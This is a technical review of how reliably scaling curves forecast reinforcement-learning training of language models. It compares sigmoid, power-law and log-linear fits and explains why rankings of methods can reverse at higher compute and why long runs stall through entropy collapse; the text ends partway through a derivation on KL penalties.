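For their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with the ScaleRL recipe and 2,048 answers per step. The run produced about 75 data points. The sigmoid fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 0.645 and matched the scores over the next 50,000. They also fitted curves to other stretches of the run and compared the sigmoid with a power law.

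| Formula | GPU-hours used for the fit | Ceiling A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,500–50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| Sigmoid | 0–50,000 | 0.645 | 1.70 |
| Sigmoid | 5,000–50,000 | 0.645 | 1.67 |
| Sigmoid | 0–100,000 | 0.655 | 1.56 |
| Power law | 1,500–50,000 | 1.0 | – |
| Power law | 5,000–50,000 | 0.74 | – |

The first power-law fit implied that the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt, but the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when it was fitted to high-compute points alone, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, which aren't available early in a run.

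The power law fails because, plotted against the logarithm of compute, it flattens throughout, while the fitted sigmoid for this run steepens until its midpoint at about 10,900 GPU-hours. The closest a power law can come to that early stretch is a nearly straight line, which has a ceiling far above the data. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours removes part of the stretch and lowers the ceiling to 0.74.

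Including the second half of the run in the fit raised the sigmoid's ceiling by only 0.01, which is within the error margin. This is good evidence that the formula describes a stable run well, but it comes from one data set, and Interconnects called for a study that reproduces the trends with other data. Khatri and colleagues did train on math and code together, and the later scores again followed the fitted curves, with ceilings of 0.595 for math and 0.615 for code.

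### What the extrapolation tests covered

The standard fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is more compute than many entire academic runs use. Including those hours made no difference to the fit for the 100,000 GPU-hour run. But less stable methods often flatten too soon or depart from the curve in this period, and a researcher who has only those hours can't tell whether the run is a stable one.

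The tests also extend to only two to three times the compute used for the fit. For the three main tests, the table shows the share of the total gain reached by the end of the fit and by the end of the test, as implied by the published values of C_mid and B.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Tested up to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at end of fit | Share of gain at end of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
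| 8 billion parameters, 768 answers per step | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, 2,048 answers per step | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |

In each case the model had made about nine tenths of its gain before the forecast began. For the largest run, the formula gives a gain between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours of less than 5% of the total, or about three percentage points at most. A forecast of no further change would have been off by about that much. The tests are strong evidence that ScaleRL remains stable and levels off where the fit predicts, but much weaker evidence that the steep middle of a curve can be predicted from its beginning, which forecasting from a short run would require.

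Going from 1,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours takes between six and seven doublings of compute, while the longest of these tests, on Scout, covered one and a half doublings.

### Two continued runs on Qwen3-14B

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula, the log-linear law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Each doubling of compute adds 0.69 × b points. C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The formula has no ceiling, but scores cannot exceed 100%, so it must fail at some point.

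Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in two runs, one on 48,000 math problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. In each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, and they then updated its weights four times. They fitted both formulas to the scores up to step 200, at about 4,000 GPU-hours, and continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

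Khatri and colleagues fitted scores on problems from the same source as the training data. Cheng and colleagues used five outside benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench for programming and ACPBench for planning. This is a harder test, because the formula has to predict performance on different kinds of problems as well as at higher compute.

Up to step 200, the two formulas fitted about equally well. For the average over the five benchmarks, R², the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for, was above 0.99 with either formula. For single benchmarks it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, and the two formulas never differed by more than 0.04. The log-linear law fitted slightly better in three of the ten cases, although it has one fewer adjustable parameter.

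After step 200, the two formulas' predictions diverged. The math-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run with coding problems flattened. For that run, the sigmoid was more accurate on MATH-500, AIME, ACPBench and the average, while the log-linear law increasingly overestimated the scores. Adding a fairly small number of coding problems seems to have changed which formula predicted better, but each mixture had only one run, so some of the difference could be chance. In both runs, the forecasts were more reliable for math than for coding and planning.

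The fitted values for AIME 2024 in the run with coding problems show how fast the two formulas diverge:

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid forecast | Log-linear forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
| 40,000 | 47% | 67% |
| 400,000 | 47% | 89% |

The formulas differ by one point at the end of the fitted range, by 20 points at ten times the compute, and by 42 points at a hundred times. Continuing the run to 8,000 GPU-hours was enough to favor the sigmoid in this case, but the data from the first 4,000 would not have been enough to choose between the formulas.

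Some of the fitted ceilings are clearly not real limits. For the math-only run, the fitted ceiling was 100% on both MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, the highest value the procedure allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the run scored 35.3% at step 200, and the fitted midpoint was beyond a million GPU-hours. The data points were evidently too few or too noisy to determine the ceiling.

The predicted ceiling can depend even on how compute is measured. In the run with coding problems, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same LiveCodeBench scores twice and got a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so it had almost finished improving according to the fit based on steps, but still had about 12 points to gain according to the fit based on GPU-hours. On the other benchmarks, the two ceilings differed by three points or less.

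### Why different formulas fit the same scores

Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study of how pretraining affects later gains from RL, derives the log-linear law in this way, as the first-order approximation to the sigmoid around a chosen level of compute. If q is the share of the total gain made so far, the slope of the sigmoid against log C is

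$$\frac{dR}{d\log C} = (A - R_0)\,B\,q(1-q)$$

The slope is greatest at the midpoint, where q is 0.5. Between 25% and 75% of the gain, a straight line can match the sigmoid to within about 1% of the total gain. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, compute triples over this range. If the total gain is 40 points, the line and the sigmoid differ by at most about 0.4 points, which is about the sampling error of a single measurement.

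Under the same formula, a straight line drawn from a very short run would underestimate the middle of the curve, because the slope is only 36% of its maximum when the model has made 10% of its total gain. A line drawn from the middle would overestimate the end. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also warns that slopes measured very early or close to the ceiling tend to be smaller and harder to predict.

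Cheng and colleagues go further and derive both formulas from a simplified account of what RL does. In their account, a model first picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. After an early phase its execution stops improving, and training changes only u, the probability of picking a strategy that works. With a very weak KL penalty, u changes according to

$$\frac{du}{dC} = k\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

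where k is a constant. One factor of u(1 − u) appears because the training signal comes from the contrast between successes and failures, so there must be some of each. The other appears because the same change in the model's internal scores moves a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. At u = 0.95, progress is 28 times slower than at u = 0.5. The resulting curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, but it is not exactly a sigmoid in log C, and it is certainly not a straight line.

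Cheng and colleagues prove that, over a stretch in which u rises from a to b, a sigmoid and a log-linear curve can each match the benchmark score with an error of order (b − a)². For short stretches, halving the length therefore cuts the error bound to about a quarter. Both formulas are local approximations that fit well because the range is limited, so a good fit there is no evidence about what comes later. Even in this idealized setting, the fitted A need not equal the score that the model finally reaches.

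The size of the error bound is less clear. The main text puts it below 1% over ranges of u up to 30 percentage points wide, but an appendix example in which u rises from 0.65 to 0.95 has bounds of 4.9% for the sigmoid and 1.75% for the log-linear law. The proof also assumes a single training problem and execution that no longer improves, so it makes the formulas plausible but does not show that real runs follow them.

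Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, arrive at a third formula. They summarize the model by a single number, its expected reward, and treat training as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring moving through thick oil. The reward is drawn towards a stable level R_∞, and the momentum in the optimizer, which carries part of each update over into the next, plays the role of the weight's inertia. If the damping is strong, the reward after t steps follows an exponential curve:

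$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here τ is the number of steps in which the remaining distance shrinks to about 37% of its earlier value. Keeping the inertia in the equation gives the curve a slow start. The full curve fitted the training rewards of three models on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems, at two group sizes, with an R² of at least 0.91. Ghosh and colleagues tested their predictions about instability and oscillation only in a much simpler system, and left testing them on a full language model for later.

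An exponential approaches its ceiling faster than a sigmoid. If 7% of the gain remains at 50,000 GPU-hours, as in Khatri and colleagues' largest run, an exponential that started from zero compute would leave about 0.5% at 100,000 GPU-hours, while their sigmoid leaves 2.3%. For a total gain of 40 points, the two forecasts differ by 0.7 points, which is less than the error margin on the ceiling. A high R² is therefore weak evidence for any one of these formulas, and even a successful forecast near the end of a run may be consistent with several of them.

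### The straight line in Muse Spark's training

A run behind a released product also followed a log-linear curve. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rose smoothly. Meta presents this as evidence that its new training system delivers predictable gains, but gives no fitted ceiling.

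The straight line can't continue forever, because neither measure can exceed 100%. The line suggests that the run was still in the part of its curve where the final bend is hard to see. A mixture of easy and hard problems could also make that part longer, since scores on the hard problems may only be starting to rise when scores on the easy ones have levelled off. Neither explanation lets us predict when the bend will come. The training-data curve is the less useful of the two for forecasting, because a model can improve on problems it has trained on without improving as much on new ones.

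Meta plotted the scores against steps, but the compute used per step can change during a run. Muse Spark's training penalized thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. Steps usually take fewer GPU-hours when answers are shorter, so a line that is straight against steps may bend when plotted against compute. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, the logarithms of steps and compute stayed nearly proportional, yet switching between them still moved one fitted ceiling by ten points.

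### Sampling error and the ceiling

Suppose the sigmoid is exactly the right formula. An early stretch of training still says little about the ceiling. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula simplifies to

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^B}\,C^B$$

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only in a single fraction, so two runs can begin almost identically even if one has twice the total gain and a later midpoint.

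Take two runs that both start at 20%, with B = 1.92. The first has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at 2,542 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint at 3,647. After 1,000 GPU-hours they score 24.3% and 24.6%, a difference that can be smaller than the standard error of a single measurement on 16,000 answers. At 2,500 GPU-hours they are about five points apart, and at 16,000 they score 49% and 77%. To tell them apart, a researcher has to train until at least one of the curves begins to bend. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* likewise concludes that fitting the full sigmoid takes runs long enough to show both the transition and the plateau.

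Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured this problem in pretraining. A pretraining law predicts how a model's error falls with size and data, and includes a floor, the error that would remain however large the model became. This floor corresponds to the ceiling in an RL curve. Lourie and colleagues estimated the law several times, each from a fresh sample of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the measured runs, but their floors varied greatly, and the forecasts for much larger models varied with them. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to saturate.

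The assumption about the floor can reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of placing the normalization layers in a language model, pre-norm and post-norm. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested. The extrapolated curves eventually favored post-norm when each design could have its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both were assumed to share one. The experiments had not measured the floor well enough to decide between these forecasts, so Lourie and colleagues relied on the comparison near the sizes they had tested and on the fact that post-norm was harder to tune.

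The experiments by Lourie and colleagues involved no RL, but the statistical argument applies to any curve whose end level has to be estimated from its beginning. Forecasting may be harder for RL in one respect, because an RL curve usually comes from a single run, whereas they could do hundreds of small ones. Successive points on the curve share whatever was peculiar to that run. If it happened to start well, every point is a little high, and measuring more often does not correct the error.

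For the same reason, a fit can be stable and still be wrong. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used the sigmoid to compare training methods by the share of problems solved so far. Across 100 fits in one check, the standard deviation of the ceiling was only 1.1%. The study advises caution about differences smaller than that, and treats the fitted ceilings as a useful extra measure but "not a substitute for real long-running performance". Repeated fits can show how much the result depends on noise in the points, but not whether the true curve keeps following the formula after the last point.

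Some runs do not fit the formula. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fitted sigmoids to the first 71% of the points in each run, on average, and checked them against the rest. Most runs that used RL alone, or combined it with training on worked examples in a single stage, followed the curve. For unstable runs that did not, the paper used the best score within the compute budget, or before the collapse, as the ceiling instead of a fitted value. A sigmoid with a ceiling above the starting score can only rise and level off, so it cannot predict that a run is about to get worse.

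## Why the better method at small compute can be the worse one later

Researchers use many short runs to compare two methods and keep the one that is ahead, rather than to forecast a final score. In the sigmoid formula, a change of method can affect the ceiling A or the efficiency, which depends on the midpoint C_mid and the steepness B. Some changes improve both. Others raise the ceiling but slow the start, so they look worse in a short run.

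### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose two methods start from the same model, which scores 0.30, and follow the sigmoid exactly. Method X has a ceiling of 0.52, B = 2 and a midpoint at 1,000 GPU-hours. Method Y has a ceiling of 0.61, B = 1.5 and a midpoint at 2,500 GPU-hours. At 500 GPU-hours, the term (C_mid/C)^B is 4 for X and 11.2 for Y, so X has made a fifth of its total 22-point gain and Y about a twelfth of its total 31-point gain.

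| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.344 | 0.325 | X by 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.410 | 0.363 | X by 4.7 points |
| 1,400 | 0.446 | 0.392 | X by 5.4 points |
| 4,000 | 0.507 | 0.507 | none |
| 8,000 | 0.517 | 0.564 | Y by 4.7 points |
| 16,000 | 0.519 | 0.592 | Y by 7.3 points |

A comparison that stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours would show X well ahead of Y, with its lead still growing. With 16,000 test answers per method, the gap would be about eight times its standard error. Measuring more carefully would only confirm the lead, because X is better at that point. But X has already made half its eventual gain by then, while Y has made only a fifth.

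### Longer answers and larger batches

The ScaleRL experiments contain real cases of this trade. Khatri and colleagues fitted the following curves to runs of their 8-billion-parameter model.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 answers per step, about 14,000 tokens each at most | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 answers per step | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
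| 512 answers per step | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |

Allowing longer answers and using the larger batch each raised the ceiling by 0.035, more than the error margin of 0.02. Each also more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. Part of this delay arises because each step uses more compute, so the model gets fewer updates per GPU-hour.

The table does not give the starting score, but if it was 30% for every run, the run with longer answers overtakes the standard one at about 35,000 GPU-hours and the run with the larger batch does so at about 38,000. Assuming a starting score of 20% or 40% instead changes these figures by up to 8,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, which is 28 times the compute of a three-day run on eight GPUs, both runs would still be about seven points behind the standard one. Someone who compared raw scores at that point would have kept the standard settings.

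The smallest batch shows no such trade-off. Its ceiling is within the error margin of the standard run's, and its midpoint comes slightly later, so cutting the batch from 768 to 512 answers gained no speed in these fits.

### What moved the baseline's ceiling

Before building ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in a baseline that resembles GRPO without the KL penalty. Two of the changes that raised the ceiling, the 32-bit last layer and a new loss function, both involve the same quantity. Large RL systems use one program to write answers and another to update the weights. For each token, the second program calculates the ratio

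$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(\text{token})}$$

where π_gen is the probability that the token had when the first program wrote it, and π_train is its probability under the weights now in training. With identical weights and exact arithmetic, ρ would be 1. In practice the two programs round differently, especially in the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities. Computing this layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs reduces the mismatch. This was the precision change that raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

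The loss function determines what the update does with ρ. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit. If a token belongs to a correct answer and its ρ has passed a limit such as 1.26, DAPO drops the token from the update. An alternative called CISPO keeps the token and caps its weight. Each token then contributes

$$\min(\rho, \epsilon_{\max})\;\hat{A}\;\log \pi_{\text{train}}(\text{token})$$

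to the objective, where Â is the advantage and the training program treats the capped weight as a constant. With a cap of 5, a token with a ρ of 10 still counts, with weight 5. CISPO raised the ceiling well above DAPO's, and so did GSPO, which uses one ratio for a whole answer.

DAPO's ceiling also depends on its clipping limit. As Khatri and colleagues loosened the limit, the ceiling rose and then fell. CISPO gave much the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. The result of a comparison between the two methods can therefore depend on how carefully someone tuned DAPO.

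Normalization mattered much less. The curves were similar whether the advantages were divided by the standard deviation within each problem's group, by the standard deviation across the whole batch, or not at all. Khatri and colleagues also class the way training averages the loss, so that each answer, each problem or each token counts equally, as mainly affecting speed. The baseline runs alone do not fully support this, because averaging by problem also reached the highest ceiling in those runs. So did permanently dropping problems that the model had mastered, which they put in the same class. The classification depends more on the longer runs that followed.

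### The same changes inside the full recipe

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into ScaleRL. They then switched one component at a time back to the baseline's version and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The baseline versions included the DAPO loss, a last layer without 32-bit precision, the older normalization and averaging, and a penalty on long answers. The variants' ceilings were all within about 0.02 of one another. The 32-bit last layer had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the baseline, but it made almost no difference in ScaleRL.

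This can happen when several components protect against the same fault. If either of two changes is enough to keep bad ratios from spoiling the updates, adding the first brings a large gain, but removing either one once both are in place does little harm. Khatri and colleagues explain the 32-bit result roughly this way, saying the precision fix helps GRPO and DAPO losses most because it reduces their numerical instability.

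Some of the contrast may come from fitting the baseline curves to shorter runs. Excluding the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a 4,000 GPU-hour baseline run leaves about 17 points to fit. The error margin of 0.02 comes from runs four times as long, so the margin for the baseline ceilings is probably wider. Still, 0.09 is a large difference to attribute to error.

The components did change how fast the full recipe learned. To compare speeds, Khatri and colleagues refitted the curves with the same ceiling for all variants. B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 with the DAPO loss. If their midpoints were equal, ScaleRL would reach 90% of its gain at 3.0 times the midpoint compute, and the DAPO variant at 3.5 times.

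Even a difference in steepness alone can mislead in a short run, because the steeper of two curves with the same ceiling and midpoint is lower until the midpoint. At 40% of the midpoint compute, ScaleRL, which has the steeper curve, would have made 14% of its gain and the slower variant 16%.

The 32-bit layer mattered again on the larger model, Llama-4 Scout, which did worse when Khatri and colleagues removed the layer from a run. A result such as "this change raises the ceiling by nine points" therefore holds for one recipe on one model. Most short studies add a new component to plain GRPO, so they measure how much it improves plain GRPO.

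### Group size and the size of the budget

How many answers should the model write for each problem? Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips, with three base models, to find out how the best choice depends on the budget. They count compute in answers:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here B_p is the number of problems per step, n is the group size and M is the number of updates. With 32 problems per step and a budget of a million answers, groups of 8 allow about 3,900 updates, and groups of 512 allow only 61.

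The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on either 6,000 easy problems, which the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, or 5,000 hard ones, which it solved at most about 6% of the time. They compared group sizes from 8 to 2,048 to find which gave the best score on held-out problems for each amount of compute.

Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, while larger groups improved for longer. The best group size therefore grew with the compute budget, but with 32 problems per step it stopped growing at 512 on the easy set, and groups as large as 2,048 did no better. On the hard set it stopped growing at a smaller size, and groups of 512 finished with a lower score than smaller groups.

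Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that larger groups helped in different ways on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, they mainly raised the share of problems the model got right in all four of four attempts, so it became more reliable. On hard problems, they mainly raised the share it got right at least once in four attempts, so it could solve more problems at least some of the time. When the model's success rate on a problem is 1%, 28% of groups of 128 attempts contain no correct answer, compared with 92% of groups of 8.

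The limit on group size is lower on the hard set, even though hard problems need more attempts, because the model fails many of them at any group size and large groups spend much of their compute on these failures. Smaller groups leave compute for more updates on the problems the model can solve. The best group size also depends on how the model is scored. On problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, larger groups kept raising the share of problems with at least one correct answer, but groups of 64 gave the highest share with all four answers correct.

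A simple theory predicts that small groups should win. For a single training problem, the remaining error after M updates is at most of order

$$\frac{a}{nM} + \frac{b}{M}$$

where a and b are constants. The first term depends only on the total number of answers, and the second shrinks only with more updates. For a fixed total, many small updates should therefore beat a few large ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues think the prediction fails because real training involves many problems at once, and an update that helps with one can hurt another. After equal compute with groups of 8, the model had almost stopped solving some of the easy problems, all of which it could solve at least 30% of the time before training. Groups of 128 spread the gains more evenly.

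Larger groups also give a more accurate average reward, and so more accurate advantages. To test whether this explained why larger groups did better, Cheng, Xie and colleagues calculated advantages from 256 answers but trained on only 64 of them. The model did about as well as with ordinary groups of 64, and worse than when trained on all 256. They attribute the gain from larger groups to wider exploration, although a group of 256 also gives the model four times as many answers to learn from.

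Group size mattered much less in the ScaleRL experiments. Khatri and colleagues fixed the total at 768 answers per step, tried groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32, and got ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610. They call the curves essentially unchanged, but suggest that larger batches may show clearer differences. Most of the range tested in *IsoCompute Playbook* lies above 32, so the two results do not conflict.

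Larger groups also beat groups of 8 at high compute for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same pattern appeared with CISPO and with PPO, an older RL algorithm. But the best group size varied with the model and the amount of data. With groups of 128 on easy problems, Qwen3 and Llama both stalled or got worse on held-out problems. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size stopped growing at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

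### Adjusting the learning rate

A fair comparison of batch sizes also has to adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that a rate of 10⁻⁶ worked well at 1,024 answers per step. They then tried three ways of adjusting it for 8,192 answers. Keeping the rate at 10⁻⁶ made learning slow, and raising it in proportion to the batch, to 8 × 10⁻⁶, made training unstable. The best rule used the square root:

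$$\eta = 10^{-6}\sqrt{\frac{B_p \times n}{1024}}$$

For a batch of 8,192 answers, this gives a learning rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. A researcher who enlarges the batch without raising the learning rate will underrate the larger batch, and the error may be worst in a short run, where a slow start matters most. This could also affect the ScaleRL batch comparison. Khatri and colleagues list a single learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for the standard setup. Under the square-root rule, the rate for the batch of 2,048 would be about 1.6 times as high. If they kept the listed rate for that batch, it may explain some of the run's slow start.

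### Crossings in smaller experiments

Rankings can also change within a few hundred updates. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with RAFT++, which learns only from correct answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT++ improved faster for about 100 rounds of sampling, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the change to entropy. Because RAFT++ did not train on wrong answers, it quickly concentrated on a few ways of answering and had little left to explore. In a test on a Llama model, raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved the later part of the RAFT++ run. But the final difference between the methods was small. Over three mathematics tests, GRPO averaged 56.3% and RAFT++ 56.1% with the Qwen model, and 28.4% and 27.6% with the Llama model. Someone who chose RAFT++ based on the first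 100 rounds would therefore have lost less than a percentage point.

He, Qu and colleagues (2025) reported a later separation in *JustRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 4,380 steps, which took 32 GPUs about 15 days (some 11,500 GPU-hours), a long run for so small a model. They also trained two variants for more than 3,000 steps. One penalized answers that came close to the length limit. The other combined that penalty with a more lenient checker, which accepted correct answers that the simple rule had marked wrong.

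The three runs stayed close together on AIME 2024 for about 2,000 steps. After that, the plain recipe reached 55%, while the variant with the penalty levelled off at 50% and the variant with both changes at 45%. Entropy was 1.2 to 1.4 in the plain run and only 0.5 to 0.6 in the other two. Step 2,000 came after roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, so a typical short comparison would have given no reason to reject either change.

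He and colleagues report only one run of each variant on this short test, so the ten-point gap is more convincing than the five-point one. They didn't test the lenient checker without the penalty, so its separate effect is unknown. In ScaleRL, adding a length penalty changed the ceiling by no more than the error margin, which also suggests that the effect of a change depends on the rest of the training recipe.

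### Short comparisons that held up

The best evidence for shorter comparisons comes from ScaleRL. Khatri and colleagues chose its components mostly based on runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. In tests at 16,000 GPU-hours, the full recipe slightly outperformed every variant in either ceiling or speed, so none of the choices tested had become a mistake at four times the compute. But they had ranked the methods by fitted ceilings where they could, and 4,000 GPU-hours is about seven times what eight GPUs provide in three days.

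Studies that used much less compute also produced some correct findings. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared popular techniques on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in runs of at most 500 steps. They used the results to build a simple method called Lite PPO. It subtracts the average reward of the problem's group from each reward, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and gives each token equal weight in the loss. On models that had only been pretrained, it beat both GRPO and DAPO, which use more elaborate combinations of techniques.

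ScaleRL uses the same normalization as Lite PPO and, judging by the formulas, the same averaging, though Liu and colleagues call it token-level and Khatri and colleagues call it prompt-level. A study of 500-step runs had therefore picked two components that a far larger study later chose too, but it was less reliable for judging how much they matter. In the short runs on the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed while Lite PPO kept improving, but switching to the older normalization and averaging in ScaleRL had almost no effect on the ceiling.

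The agreement is also only partial. Liu and colleagues found that equal weight per token helped pretrained models, but equal weight per answer worked better for models that had been trained further. Khatri and colleagues had trained their model on worked reasoning before RL, so this finding would have favored equal weight per answer, which they did not choose.

Findings that a technique makes little difference seem to hold fairly well over longer training. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation added little once they had removed groups that were all correct or all wrong, and the ScaleRL runs showed similar results. But on very easy data, where nearly all rewards are the same, Liu and colleagues found that the division inflates the updates and destabilizes training. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found similarly little difference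 among versions of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In 100 runs, none of 20 variants beat the original.

*JustRL* supports the same view over a longer run. Its plain recipe, GRPO with a raised clipping limit and fixed settings throughout, averaged 54.9% over nine mathematics tests. ProRL-V2, which trained the same starting model in nine stages with changing settings, averaged 53.1% and used about twice as many tokens. He and colleagues used the same plain recipe to train a second model, which scored 64.3%, against 63.8% for a rival method that gives the model partial solutions as hints. The leads are small, but the plain recipe did at least about as well as the more complex methods. He and colleagues say that they cannot tell which part of the recipe is responsible, and that even longer runs might still need the extra techniques.

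A ranking from long runs can also fail when the task changes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes RL on 3,323 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. The researchers included CISPO because of its high ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, but CISPO came last of three because its entropy collapsed. The best method learned only from correct proofs of problems that the model solved at most half the time.

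That is close to the approach that made RAFT++ lose entropy too early, apart from the restriction to harder problems. The two studies of CISPO also measured success differently. Khatri and colleagues used average accuracy on held-out problems, whereas the Lean experiments used the number of training problems the model had solved at least once, a measure that favors a method that keeps trying different proofs.

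## Why long runs stall or collapse

Loss of entropy, which put CISPO last in the Lean experiments, is one of several problems that can stop a run from improving. A run stalls when its scores flatten but the model keeps what it has learned, and it collapses when its scores fall, sometimes to almost nothing. Both often begin after a short run would have ended.

### Falling entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy dropped steeply at the start and then crept towards zero while the validation score climbed. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple formula links the two:

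$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here R is the validation score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and data set. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and the score is b − a. Cui and colleagues treat this value as the run's ceiling because, in their account, the model's score rises as its entropy falls and stops improving when no entropy is left.

Entropy falls because training mostly confirms what the model already prefers. To a first approximation, one update changes it by

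$$\Delta H \approx -c\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

where π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage and c is a positive constant. If likely tokens tend to earn more reward than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy goes down. It goes up only when unlikely tokens turn out well or likely ones turn out badly. Cui and colleagues measured a covariance that stayed mostly positive throughout training.

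A formula fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point. That range covers only a tenth of the training, and the formula predicts the score at a given entropy without predicting when a run will reach it. The formula is also close to a straight line when entropy is low, since e^H is then roughly 1 + H. The figures of 73% and 76% fit that line well. Early points can establish the line's slope, but b − a is the true ceiling only if the slope stays the same for the rest of the run.

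Two earlier results are also evidence against a general law. If a and b depended only on the model and the data, runs with equal entropy would have equal scores. Khatri and colleagues found different results on outside tests for two runs with nearly the same entropy at each step, and in *JustRL* the run with the highest entropy had the highest score. Cui and colleagues limit their claim to training that does nothing to keep entropy up, and the *JustRL* recipe raised the clipping limit to do this. So b − a, like the sigmoid's ceiling, holds only for a given recipe.

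Cui and colleagues tried two remedies, both aimed at the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the high-covariance tokens. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, the methods beat GRPO by 2.0% on average for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

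Ordinary entropy bonuses and KL penalties did not work for Cui and colleagues, but Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia had some success with related methods. Their paper, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), reports that a small KL penalty, a raised clipping limit and a bonus that switches on when entropy drops below a target each slowed the loss of entropy to some degree. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the KL penalty suits a model like theirs, which had already learned to write long solutions before RL, while the case for dropping it mostly concerns base models.

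Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, only delayed the fall. However, rewards at a temperature of 0.6 started higher but then deteriorated, while rewards at 1.2 rose steadily and overtook them.

More entropy does not always help. When Liu, Diao and colleagues tightened the lower clipping limit, entropy stayed higher but the model learned less. Very low entropy has a drawback besides the stall, though. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severely entropy collapsed, the worse the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

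### A KL penalty that comes to dominate

A KL penalty can also cause a stall. Suppose the reward rises by g for each unit of distance d that the model moves away from its reference policy. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small distance, so the training objective is about

$$J(d) = g\,d - \beta d^2$$

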